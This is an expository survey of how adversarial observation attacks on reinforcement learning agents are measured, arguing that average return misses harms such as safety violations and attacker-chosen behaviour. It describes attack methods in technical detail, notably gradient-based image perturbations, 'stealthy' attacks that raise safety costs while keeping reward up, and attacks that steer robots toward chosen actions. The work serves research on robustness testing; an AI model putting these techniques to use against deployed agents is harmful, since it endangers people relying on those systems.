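# Measuring what adversarial attacks do to the outcomes of reinforcement learning agents, beyond average return

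## Attacks on reinforcement learning agents and the average return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by collecting numerical rewards from its environment. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots and drive cars. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with such an agent to make it act badly, often by changing its camera image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually grade an attack by how much it lowers the agent's average total reward.

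### The agent and its return

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. In Pong, an early table-tennis video game, it includes the positions of the ball and paddles and the direction the ball is travelling. The agent receives only an observation of the state, which in Pong is a picture of the screen. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, gave their agent four consecutive grey-scale frames at a time, since a single frame does not show the ball's direction. The agent could move up, move down or stand still. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play went on.

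The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many researchers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

Chance plays a part in most environments and in many policies, so one policy earns different returns in different episodes. The average return of a policy $\pi$ is the expectation over all the episodes it might produce, each weighted by its probability:

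$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as maximising this expectation, without the discount. Training searches for a policy with a high $J$. Researchers cannot compute $J$ exactly for all but small tasks, so they estimate it by running the policy several times and averaging the returns.

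### Observation attacks

An observation attack changes what the agent observes and leaves the true state alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the formal account on which much later work builds. At each time step:

1. The environment is in its true state $s$.
2. The attacker replaces the agent's view of $s$ with a view of some nearby state $s'$.
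3. The policy picks an action that would suit $s'$.
4. The environment carries out that action and moves on from $s$, not from $s'$.

In Pong, the attacker does damage only by changing the agent's choice of action, and does not directly alter the ball, the paddle or the score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route by GPS. The reading is slightly off, so the car turns where it expects the opening to be and hits the wall. A wrong action also affects the next step, because it changes where the car actually is. Small errors can therefore add up over an episode, which cannot happen when an image classifier mislabels a single picture.

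They also built a toy environment with three states in which an attacker reduces the best ordinary policy's total reward to zero just by swapping one state for another in the agent's observations. A policy that acts at random earns more under the same attack because it ignores its observations, so false ones don't lower its reward.

Every study sets an attack budget, because an attacker who could show the agent anything would make the problem trivial. Formally, the budget is a set $B(s)$ of permitted substitutes for each state, such as all readings within the sensor's error. For images, it is usually a number, epsilon ($\epsilon$), that caps how much any pixel may change. A budget can also limit how often the attacker acts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that allows attacks on only some time steps.

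The simplest way to spend such a budget is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers had developed against image classifiers. It calculates, for each pixel, which direction of change would push the policy away from its preferred action, and then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

where $x$ is the observation and $L$ is a loss that grows as the policy departs from the action it would have chosen. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used it on fully trained policies for four Atari games, with three different training algorithms. Behzadan and Munir had tried the same method on a Pong agent some weeks earlier, though with the aim of corrupting the agent's training.

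In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's performance by half or more. They measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, where an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so rounding the altered picture to 8 bits restores the original. This strongest version of the attack requires access to the policy's own network to calculate the gradient. Huang and colleagues also computed the changes on a substitute policy, trained separately for the same game, and applied them to the target. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less, but it still reduced performance significantly in most games.

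Attackers can also alter the agent's actions, falsify its rewards, or control an opponent whose behaviour makes the agent perform badly. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Unlike an observation attack, an opponent's move changes the true state, and the agent may perceive that change correctly.

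### The usual score

Call the average return without an attack $J_{\text{clean}}$ and the average return under attack $J_{\text{adv}}$. The usual score is the difference:

$$\Delta J = J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}$$

A 20-point drop in return is large in Pong, where returns range from −21 to +21 according to Zhang and colleagues, but negligible in a game that awards thousands of points. Most researchers therefore divide the drop by the clean return and report a fraction or a percentage. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, uses the percentage drop as its primary measure. On a simulated running task, the attack's patch reduces the agent's return by 98.4%, compared with 9.3% for a random patch. *CIVA* (2026) also reports the percentage drop, along with measures of how much the action probabilities move and how visible the change to the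 image is.

All of these are estimates, and the number of episodes behind them varies. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses twenty for each saved version of an agent, and *CIVA* uses five. With so few episodes, chance can shift the mean. *TRAP* therefore also reports the share of episodes in which the attacked return is lower than the clean one. On the survival game Crafter, the return is lower in 98.1% of episodes with its own patch and in 43.9% with the random patch. The random patch barely changes the average, and 43.9% is about what one would expect if the two returns differed only by chance.

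The normalised score has a more careful form in Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, a system from May 2026 that searches automatically for strong observation attacks. Its main target is DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and picks its actions from the model's internal state. For an attack configuration $c$ the score is

$$D(c) = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}(c)}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

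The absolute value keeps the sign correct when the clean return is negative, and the 1 prevents division by zero when the clean return is zero. The added 1 also shrinks the measured drop when the clean return is small. An agent that normally earns 1 point and loses it has a drop of only 0.5, while one that loses all of 950 points has a drop of 0.999. The drop can exceed 1 because returns can go below zero. Guo and colleagues report a drop of 1.971 in Pong, which is what the formula gives if the agent goes from winning by about 19.6 points to losing by the maximum of 21.

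The main result is an average drop of 1.034 over 26 Atari games, compared with 0.497 for the better of two rival search methods. One game, PrivateEye, had a drop of 7.146. Without it, the attack's average is 0.79 and the rivals' averages are 0.42 and 0.41. The attack is still nearly twice as strong as its rivals, but the average of 1.034 does not mean that the typical agent lost everything.

Guo and colleagues do not rely on the drop alone. To choose between attacks they combine it with three other terms:

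$$U(c) = D(c) + 0.25\,F(c) - 0.15\,\log(1 + T(c)) - 0.05\,V(c)$$

$F$ is action instability, the share of decisions on which the attack changes the agent's preferred action (or, for continuous actions, shifts it by more than a small threshold). $T$ is the time the evaluation takes, and $V$ is the spread of the attacked returns across runs, on the same scale as $D$. The weights make the return count most, so changing every action would add no more to an attack's score than an extra 0.25 of drop in return.

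An attack can change many of an agent's decisions without lowering its average return. In the game Freeway, the best attack changed 52% of the agent's decisions, but the drop in return was 0.000. Either the changed actions did not affect the score, or the agent scored no points even without the attack.

There is a mathematical link between changed actions and lost return, though a loose one. Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest attack within the budget can lower the average return from any starting state by at most

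$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and $d$ is the greatest shift in action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause (measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). If the attacker cannot move the policy's choices much, the attacker cannot cost it much.

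The guarantee is weak for typical values. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $d$ is 19,802, while the discounted return can fall by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. For larger shifts, researchers have to run the attack and measure the drop in return.

### What the score is good for

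The average return is a reasonable measure of an attack's effect. The agent was trained to increase it, so a drop is a loss of exactly what the designers asked for, and nobody has to decide afterwards which events in an episode mattered. It is also a single number, so it is easy to compare several attacks on the same agent and task.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library and benchmark for this kind of testing, gives a useful example of the comparison. It plots the return against $\epsilon$ for five budgets from 0 to 0.05, then divides the area under the curve by the area for the unattacked agent, so a result of 1 means no loss. The task here is LunarLander, where the agent must land a small spacecraft. DQN and SAC are two common training algorithms. The projected gradient method is a version of the fast gradient sign method with many small steps instead of one, and the saliency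 method changes only the most influential features of the observation, two at a time.

| Attack on LunarLander, no defence | Agent trained with DQN | Agent trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.793 | 0.967 |
| Projected gradient method | 0.848 | 0.590 |
| Saliency method | 0.920 | 0.802 |

The fast gradient sign method is the least damaging of the three attacks against the SAC agent and the most damaging against the other agent. A researcher who tried only this method would have judged the SAC agent nearly immune. Each figure is based on 600 episodes, far more than most studies run.

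The comparison needs an agent that is competent before it is attacked. A third LunarLander agent, which had trained badly, appeared to improve under attack, scoring between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent was so poor that small disturbances sometimes helped it. In their highway driving task, another agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. That agent may be robust, or its policy may do much the same thing whatever it observes, like the random policy in the toy environment.

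These figures reflect what happened in an episode only through the points it earned, so a crash affects them only as far as the reward function penalises it. The RoAd-RL software can compute other measures, including the average over the worst episodes and counts of safety violations, but Mohan and colleagues report the return for the 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in their benchmark.

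## What a drop in average return can miss

Concluding that an attack did little harm because the agent's average return barely fell depends on two unstated assumptions: that the return reflects everything that matters in an episode, and that the mean adequately summarizes the returns. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Harm here means only that something people care about got worse; a strict definition would also have to say compared with what.

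### When the mean hides the change

Imagine a delivery agent whose return is 100 minus the number of minutes it is late. Without an attack, it is on time with probability 0.80 and 5 minutes late with probability 0.20. An attacker then alters its observations so that it takes a route that is usually quicker but occasionally blocked. Now it is on time with probability 0.98 and 50 minutes late with probability 0.02. The average returns are:

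$$J_{\text{clean}} = 0.80 \times 100 + 0.20 \times 95 = 99$$

$$J_{\text{adv}} = 0.98 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 50 = 99$$

The average return is unchanged, although the attack has replaced frequent short delays with rare long ones. Whether that is worse depends on the cargo. Someone waiting for groceries might prefer the attacked agent, because it is late once in fifty deliveries instead of once in five. A hospital waiting for blood might not mind a 5-minute delay but could lose a patient during a 50-minute one.

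Small tests make the problem worse. A test of 20 attacked episodes has a 67% chance of including no late deliveries. The measured average is then 100, and the attack appears to have helped the agent. With five episodes, as in *CIVA*, the chance of seeing no late deliveries is 90%.

The mean misses the harm here only if the reward misstates how bad long delays are. By subtracting one point per minute, the designers made a 50-minute delay exactly ten times as bad as a 5-minute one. If they meant that, a 2% chance of the long delay is no worse than a 20% chance of the short one. If they didn't, they should have chosen a steeper penalty. Subtracting the square of the lateness, for example, gives an average of 95 without the attack and 50 with it. But this defense of the mean applies only to rewards that already reflect how much people dislike rare disasters. Designers often choose a reward because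 an agent learns well from it, and such a reward may not reflect that dislike.

Another repair keeps the reward and reports the tail average, which is the mean return over a stated worst fraction of episodes. For the delivery agent, the result depends on the fraction:

| Worst fraction of episodes | Tail average, no attack | Tail average, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 50 |
| 5% | 95 | 80 |
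| 10% | 95 | 90 |
| 20% | 95 | 95 |

When the fraction is 20% or more, the tail includes every late delivery in both cases and the difference disappears again. A tester therefore has to choose a small fraction, which requires many episodes, since the worst 2% of 50 episodes is a single episode. Comparing the two whole distributions with a distance such as total variation avoids this choice. With enough episodes, a tester doesn't need the premise about the mean.

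### When the reward leaves something out

No statistic of the return can reveal a change that the reward function has no term for. Suppose the attacker leaves the delivery agent's delays as they were but concentrates them in one district, when before they were spread evenly across the town. The distribution of returns doesn't change, so its mean and every tail average stay the same.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested whether an attack can do damage that does not show up in the reward. They studied safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. They measured both reward and safety cost under attack, so their results show how misleading the reward alone would have been.

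They used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a walking "ant") and two tasks:

- **Run.** The robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside two boundary lines, and a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit.
- **Circle.** The robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe strip that is narrower than the circle.

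In both tasks, a robot can earn more reward by breaking the safety rule. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, discourages this by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. It adjusts the weight according to how the cost compares with the limit of 5 per episode. Without an attack, the trained agents had average costs between 0 and 4.55.

The attacks rely on critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward or cost will follow from taking a given action in a given state. At each step the attacker picks the false observation $\tilde{s}$ that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimate:

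$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{s' \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[Q(s, a)\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses its action from the false state $s'$, while the critic $Q$ evaluates that action in the true state $s$. The max-cost attack uses the cost critic, and the max-reward attack uses the reward critic. The attacker could shift each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

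Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker can make an optimal safe agent unsafe by raising its reward. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any policy that earns more must exceed that limit. The proof assumes that the agent already follows the best safe policy and that the attacker's budget is large enough to raise its reward. Trained networks are only roughly optimal, so the argument had to be tested in practice.

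The table gives average reward and cost for agents with no defence, over 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Task | No attack: reward / cost | Max-cost attack: reward / cost | Max-reward attack: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 / 0.2 | 624.9 / 184.0 | 625.1 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 / 0.0 | 339.6 / 79.0 | 359.0 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 / 1.3 | 692.9 / 65.6 | 714.4 / 120.7 |
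| Car-Circle | 446.8 / 1.3 | 248.1 / 38.6 | 296.2 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 / 4.6 | 153.2 / 24.1 | 121.9 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 / 4.5 | 185.9 / 67.4 | 232.4 / 80.6 |

The max-reward attack raised the reward by 2% to 24% in four of the six tasks, while the cost rose to between 79 and 184. A Car-Run episode had 200 steps in training, so a cost of 184 is nearly one violation per step. The drop in average return would be negative in all four tasks, as if the attack had improved the agent.

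Car-Circle and Drone-Circle are exceptions. The max-reward attack cut the reward in these tasks by 34% and 83%, which a tester who looked only at the return would have noticed. In Liu and colleagues' results, the attack maintained the reward in only four of six tasks, although they describe it as maintaining the reward. The critics may explain these drops, because they predict outcomes as if there were no attack at later steps. Liu and colleagues say that the attacks depend heavily on how well the critics have learned.

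Reporting the tail average of the reward would not have revealed the Car-Run attack. The attacked rewards have a standard deviation of about 16, so even an episode two standard deviations below the mean would earn about 593, well above the clean average of 561. The cost was close to 184 in nearly every episode, so the damage wasn't confined to a few of them.

Even random noise can make an agent less safe without lowering its average reward. When Liu and colleagues added random noise within the same budget to the drone's observations in Drone-Run, the average reward moved from 346.1 to 346.7, while the safety cost rose from 0 to 20.5.

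The reward can also fall while the agent stays safe. Liu and colleagues tested a reward-minimising attack on four of the tasks. In Ant-Run it reduced the reward by 180 points, and the cost was 0.03. A researcher who ranked attacks by the drop in return would put this one far above the max-reward attack, which raised the reward by 11 points and the cost by 119.

Ranking defences by return under attack can also mislead, because it ignores cost. Liu and colleagues trained some agents under the max-cost attack to make them more robust. Under the max-reward attack on Car-Run, one group of these agents earned 549 with a cost of 0.02, while the undefended agents earned 625 with a cost of 184, so a ranking by return would put the undefended agents first. Liu and colleagues also adapted a defence from Zhang and colleagues that penalises the policy for changing its actions when its observations change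 slightly. In Ant-Run, this defence kept the reward at 724 under the max-reward attack but left the cost at 123, about the same as with no defence.

Liu and colleagues call an attack "stealthy" if the reward does not fall. They reason that operators can easily monitor speed or distance to a goal, whereas a safety failure may give no signal until a collision. They acknowledge that a stricter definition would also exclude attacks that cause unusual rises in reward. An operator who checked for such rises might notice the 24% rise in Ant-Circle, but probably not the 2% rise in Ant-Run.

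### Later tests of the same gap

These results date from 2022. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked four of the agents that Liu and colleagues had released, and a driving agent in the MetaDrive simulator. Their attacker cannot see inside the policy or its critics, but it has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in. It uses these to train a stand-in for the policy and a model that predicts the next observation, and to learn which states a safe agent avoids. It then searches for false observations that would lead the stand-in towards those states, and shows them to the real agent.

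On MetaDrive, the average return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 under three increasing attack budgets. The average cost, which counts the steps on which the car exceeds 10 km/h, rose from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest budget. An episode can last 1,001 steps, so the attacked car was speeding for a small part of a full-length drive. This is weaker evidence of danger than the ratio of the two costs suggests, but the average return barely reflected the increase in speeding, falling by only about 4%.

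The drone's result in the Run task is more serious. Without an attack, its return was 1,137. At the smallest budget, the attack reduced the return by 27%, to 829, and caused few violations, for a cost of 8.68. At the largest budget, it reduced the return by only 15%, to 964, but caused violations on most of the 300 steps, for a cost of 256. Someone who plotted only return against budget would conclude that the attack became weaker as the budget grew.

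Fan and colleagues also found that the total safety cost can be misleading. As they raised the attack budget on the drone's Circle task from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Shorter episodes leave less time for violations, so the total cost fell at the larger budgets. They therefore recommend reporting the rates of violations and early endings alongside the total. Early endings might explain part of Liu and colleagues' result on Drone-Circle, where both the reward and the cost were low under attack.

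They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the compressed version of the camera image that its policy receives. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs and in none of 20 unattacked runs. Its reward function subtracted 10 points for leaving the track, so here the return would have reflected the failure.

Liu and colleagues' two attacks remain standard comparisons. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses both as baselines for attacks on groups of agents.

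### Attacks that steer an agent towards a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want an agent to behave in a specific way, whatever the effect on its return. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that earns reward by collecting coins. An attack that minimises the robot's return will keep it away from the coins. An attacker who wants the robot to hit a bomb needs a different attack, because the reward function doesn't take bombs into account.

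The method first trains an "intention policy" that carries out the behaviour the attacker wants. A person picks which of two short clips is closer to that behaviour, a model learns a reward from many such comparisons, and the intention policy is trained on that reward. A second network learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim acts as the intention policy would. A third network gives more weight to the moments that matter most for success. In the main experiments, a script made the comparisons instead of a person, so the labels contained no human mistakes. Each task used 1,000 to 9,000 labels.

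The victims were simulated robot arms, each well trained at one job, such as opening a window or locking a door. In one set of eight tests, the attacker tried to make the arm bring an object to within 5 cm of a place far from its proper target. In another set of eight, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its job, such as closing the window it had learned to open. Bai and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and two earlier methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. They tested each earlier method with the learned reward for the attacker's chosen behaviour and, in an "oracle" version, with the true reward. The figures below are each method's average success rate over each set of tests.

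| Attack | Object to the wrong place | Opposite of the trained job |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 63.0% | 23.6% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| PA-AD, true reward | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 1.0% |

RAT's success rate was between 72.5% and 99% in all sixteen tests. SA-RL with the true reward beat it in two, both in the wrong-place set: closing a window (99% against 72.5%) and opening a drawer (100% against 97.5%). Random noise had low success rates, so the victims rarely did these things by accident.

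These experiments show that an attacker can often choose what the victim does. An arm that freezes and an arm that puts an object where the attacker wants it have both failed at their task, and their return could drop by the same amount. Bai and colleagues measured success rates here, so the experiments do not show that the return stayed up. An arm that closes the window it should open has probably lost most of its own reward. The table also doesn't compare RAT with attacks that minimise return, because every trained attack in it aimed for the same behaviour.

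An attack can even raise an agent's score while controlling its behavior. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in the video game Space Invaders that altered an agent's observations to make it follow a policy the attacker chose. The agent had been trained with the DQN algorithm, and the attack raised its score almost to the average of Rainbow, a stronger algorithm. If only points matter, the attack did no damage, but the attacker still decided how the agent played.

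### Writing the missing property into the reward

A natural reply is that the reward was incomplete in all these cases. If violations matter, the designers should subtract points for them, and average return will then fall when an attack causes violations.

A tester can subtract a fixed penalty per unit of cost from the average rewards in Liu and colleagues' table without retraining anything. In the four tasks where the max-reward attack raised the reward, a penalty above roughly 0.6 points turns every rise into a drop. But in Ant-Run, the max-reward attack counts as worse than the reward-minimising attack only if the penalty is above about 1.6 points. At a penalty of 1, the robot under the reward-minimising attack, which is slow but safe, still looks more damaged. Liu and colleagues keep reward and cost separate, arguing that a single combined number is hard to interpret and that the right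 weight is hard to find, especially when the task reward already mixes several goals.

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether a single number can ever be sufficient. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It argues that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising a single reward will also cover the special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a list of separate rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. It also argues that one number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority among goals, and that an agent which sees only a total cannot adapt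 quickly when priorities change. Weighted sums, it adds, rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more, so the balanced policy is never chosen.

The same arithmetic applies when measuring attacks. Suppose the agent starts with the balanced policy. For any such weights, at least one of the extremes scores higher, so an attack that pushes the agent there counts as an improvement. Silver and his co-authors could answer that a better reward function, not necessarily a weighted sum, would avoid this. They may be right that a suitable function exists for most purposes, but a tester has to work with the reward function that somebody wrote.

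That person can include only what they thought of beforehand. Liu and colleagues knew that speed and boundaries mattered, and defined a cost for each. The designers of the delivery agent might never have considered that delays could all fall on one district. Measuring a property separately avoids having to decide how many minutes of delay in one district are worth a minute saved in another, but somebody still has to think of the property. If the company has kept the addresses, it can count the late deliveries in each district from its existing records.

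## Outcome properties, and how they differ from observations, actions and returns

An outcome property is a quantity that a tester chooses in advance and computes from what happened in an episode, such as the number of late deliveries in each district. Researchers also report other quantities when an agent is under attack, such as how many of its actions changed, and without an exact definition these are easily mistaken for outcome properties.

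The history of an episode up to step $t$ is the list

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

of the true states and the actions the agent took. An outcome property is a function $g$ that assigns a value $g(h_t)$ to every possible history. The value can be a yes or no, a number or a category. The tester chooses both the function and the moment of measurement before the test. That moment can be a fixed step, the end of the episode or an event such as the first delivery. Since chance plays a part, $g$ takes different values in different episodes, and their probabilities form the outcome distribution.

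The history contains true states, not observations. If an attacker makes a speedometer show 30 km/h when the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the tester has to use 50. This is easy in a simulator, where the tester can read the true speed directly. With a real car, the tester needs a record that the attacker cannot alter, because otherwise the test would rely on the falsified readings.

Choosing the function in advance makes false alarms less likely. A tester who compares eight unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of appearing to shift by luck, has a 34% chance of finding at least one such shift. Testers can still search old records for properties nobody had thought of, but they should confirm any shifts they find on new episodes.

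### Hard cases

The return is an outcome property, one of many, because the rewards depend on the states and actions in the history. The average return summarizes the distribution of returns across episodes, so it is not an outcome property, which must have a value for a single episode.

"The action changed" compares the action the agent took with the one it would have taken from a true observation, but the history contains only the first. If the policy always gives the same action for the same observation, a tester can compute the second action and write the comparison as a function of the history. The result would be zero in every unattacked episode, whatever happened in it, so it would measure whether the attack changed the agent's action and not what followed. If the policy chooses at random, there is no single second action to compute. "The battery switched from charging to discharging"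 is an outcome property, because it can be determined from the history alone.

**The time to failure** is undefined in an episode without a failure, and leaving those episodes out can make an attack look helpful. Suppose one of 100 unattacked episodes fails, at step 10. Under attack, that episode still fails at step 10, and 49 others fail at step 200. The average time to failure rises from 10 steps to 196. If the tester instead counts the steps survived in every episode, up to a limit of 300, the average falls from 297 to 248. The share of episodes that fail by step 300 also shows the harm, rising from 1% to 50%.

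An outcome property can describe one person, such as the delay for the customer at a given address, provided that the history records addresses and the tester assigns a value, such as "no order", to days when that customer orders nothing. The delay of the worst-served customer is also an outcome property, but it may not identify that customer. Suppose one of ten customers waits an extra hour each day. Without an attack, each customer is equally likely to be the one who waits, but under attack it is always the same person. The worst delay is an hour in both cases, while that person's risk of it rises from 10% to 100%. The tester has to name the person beforehand, because someone picked afterwards for having had bad luck will seem to be a victim even if there was no attack.

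An outcome property can have a value at the end of an episode even if the tester learns it later. For example, if a tank cracks during an episode and an inspector finds the crack a month later, the crack was already part of the true state when the episode ended. But if a patient dies a week after blood is delivered late, the death is not in the episode's history. The tester can either extend the episode to cover that week, or measure the delay and say that it is a proxy for the medical result.

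### What an attack can shift

An observation attack changes what the agent observes, which may change its actions and therefore the states that follow. A tester can look for a change at each stage. If the attack leaves the action probabilities unchanged in every state the agent reaches, it cannot affect later states or outcomes. If it does change those probabilities, the size of that change does not determine how much the return or any other outcome will change.

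A shift in the distribution of observations matters mainly for detecting attacks. An operator can compare incoming readings with past ones and may notice that they look wrong, whether or not the agent does damage.

A shift in the distribution of actions shows how much influence the attacker has over the agent's choices. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAPGD, an attack designed to maximise this shift. The agents drive a simulated car, and for each observation the policy gives probabilities over speeds and steering angles. Earlier attacks draw one action from these probabilities and try to push the agent away from it. Duan and colleagues argue that this often achieves little, because the agent can choose a similar action that works about as well. DAPGD instead increases the difference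 between the whole distributions for the true and false observations, measured by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

DAPGD targets action probabilities, but Duan and colleagues evaluate it by average reward, over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments. The table compares DAPGD with the strongest of seven other attacks.

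| Task | No attack | Strongest rival | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 20.34 | 19.97 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 33.75 | 33.35 |
| Button | 9.15 | 6.55 | 5.38 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best rival attack did. Most of that average comes from Button, where the drop was 45% larger, compared with 7% in Goal and 5% in Circle. When they replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with each of three other measures of the difference between two distributions, the Button agent lost less reward every time. So even the link between actions and reward depends on how the attacker measures the change in actions.

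The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulations in which the car must reach goals while avoiding hazards and boundaries. The average reward does not show whether the attacked car hit more hazards or reached fewer goals. Both would be shifts in outcomes, but only hitting more hazards would put anyone in danger.

*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of return distribution. The first is the distribution of total reward per episode, which a tester estimates by running the policy many times. The second comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict, at each step, the probabilities of the different returns it might still collect.

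Sui, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used the predicted distribution to find the moments when an agent is most fragile. For a small change $\omega$ to the observation, their influence measure is

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max \lim_{\omega \to 0} \frac{[f(\omega) - f(0)]^2}{S(\omega, 0)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the mean of the predicted returns, $S$ is the distance the whole predicted distribution moves, and the maximum is over all possible directions of the change. Dividing by $S$ makes the result independent of the units of the change, such as whether pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255.

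Sui and colleagues tested the measure on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. At step 1,355, where the measure was high, a slight change to the picture reduced the highest predicted return from 6.52 to 2.83 and changed the agent's action. The ball was falling to the lower left, and the agent moved right. Its final score was 11% lower than in the original run. At step 1,414, where the measure was low, a change to the picture shifted the predictions by less than 0.01. The two changes differed in size, so they also added the same random noise at both steps. The preferred action again changed at step 1,355, and the predictions shifted more there than at step 1,414.

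The prediction can shift far more than the agent's real prospects do, because altering the image does not change where the ball is. The measure also uses only the mean of the prediction in these experiments, so a false observation that made the agent predict rare disasters instead of frequent small losses would score zero if the mean stayed the same. Sui and colleagues note that $f$ can be another function, so a tester could use the predicted chance of a very low return instead. That would still be a prediction about reward, so it would not cover a property that the reward function omits.

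### One changed action can redirect an episode

Some researchers judge an agent's robustness by how many of its actions an attacker could change. The action certification rate, which Zhang and colleagues used, is the share of steps on which no false observation within the attacker's budget can change the agent's action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the RADIAL training method, argues that a high rate is useful but often not enough. Changing one early action can send the agent into a completely different series of states, even though 99.9% of the actions in a 1,000-step episode would count as unchanged.

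In another test, on Breakout, Sui and colleagues altered a single picture about 460 steps into a game. Play hardly changed at first, but some 300 steps later it had diverged widely. The ball missed the paddle, the agent did not choose the action that launches a new one, and the run stopped early. The agent observed every other picture correctly, and its later actions differed because the game was in different states. A count of actions changed by false observations leaves these differences out. Each of these tests compares one altered run with one original, so they show that a single change can redirect a game but not how often it does.

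Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure that follows the consequences of changed actions. Their greedy worst-case reward works as follows:

1. At each step, compute which actions the attacker might be able to cause within the budget.
2. Make the agent take the one it rates lowest.
3. Let the environment respond, and repeat from the new state until the episode ends.

In RoadRunner, an agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist attacks had a certification rate of 60.2% for changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel. The projected gradient attack reduced its score by only 3%, from 45,870 to 44,300, but its greedy worst-case reward was zero. In Pong, an agent trained with RADIAL and A3C had a certification rate of 75.5%, and its greedy worst-case reward was 21, the highest possible score. These results suggest that the certification rate alone is a poor guide to the loss to expect, although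 the games are too different to show how much loss to expect at a given rate.

The calculation of the worst-case reward may include actions that no false observation could cause, which makes the agent look too fragile. It can also miss a sequence in which a mild mistake now allows a worse one later. An exhaustive search would avoid the second error, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Oikarinen and colleagues could therefore compare the two methods only on the first 80 frames of Freeway, a game about crossing a road. The methods agreed in every episode at three attack budgets and in 37 of 40 at two others. The certification rate tracked the exhaustive result less closely.

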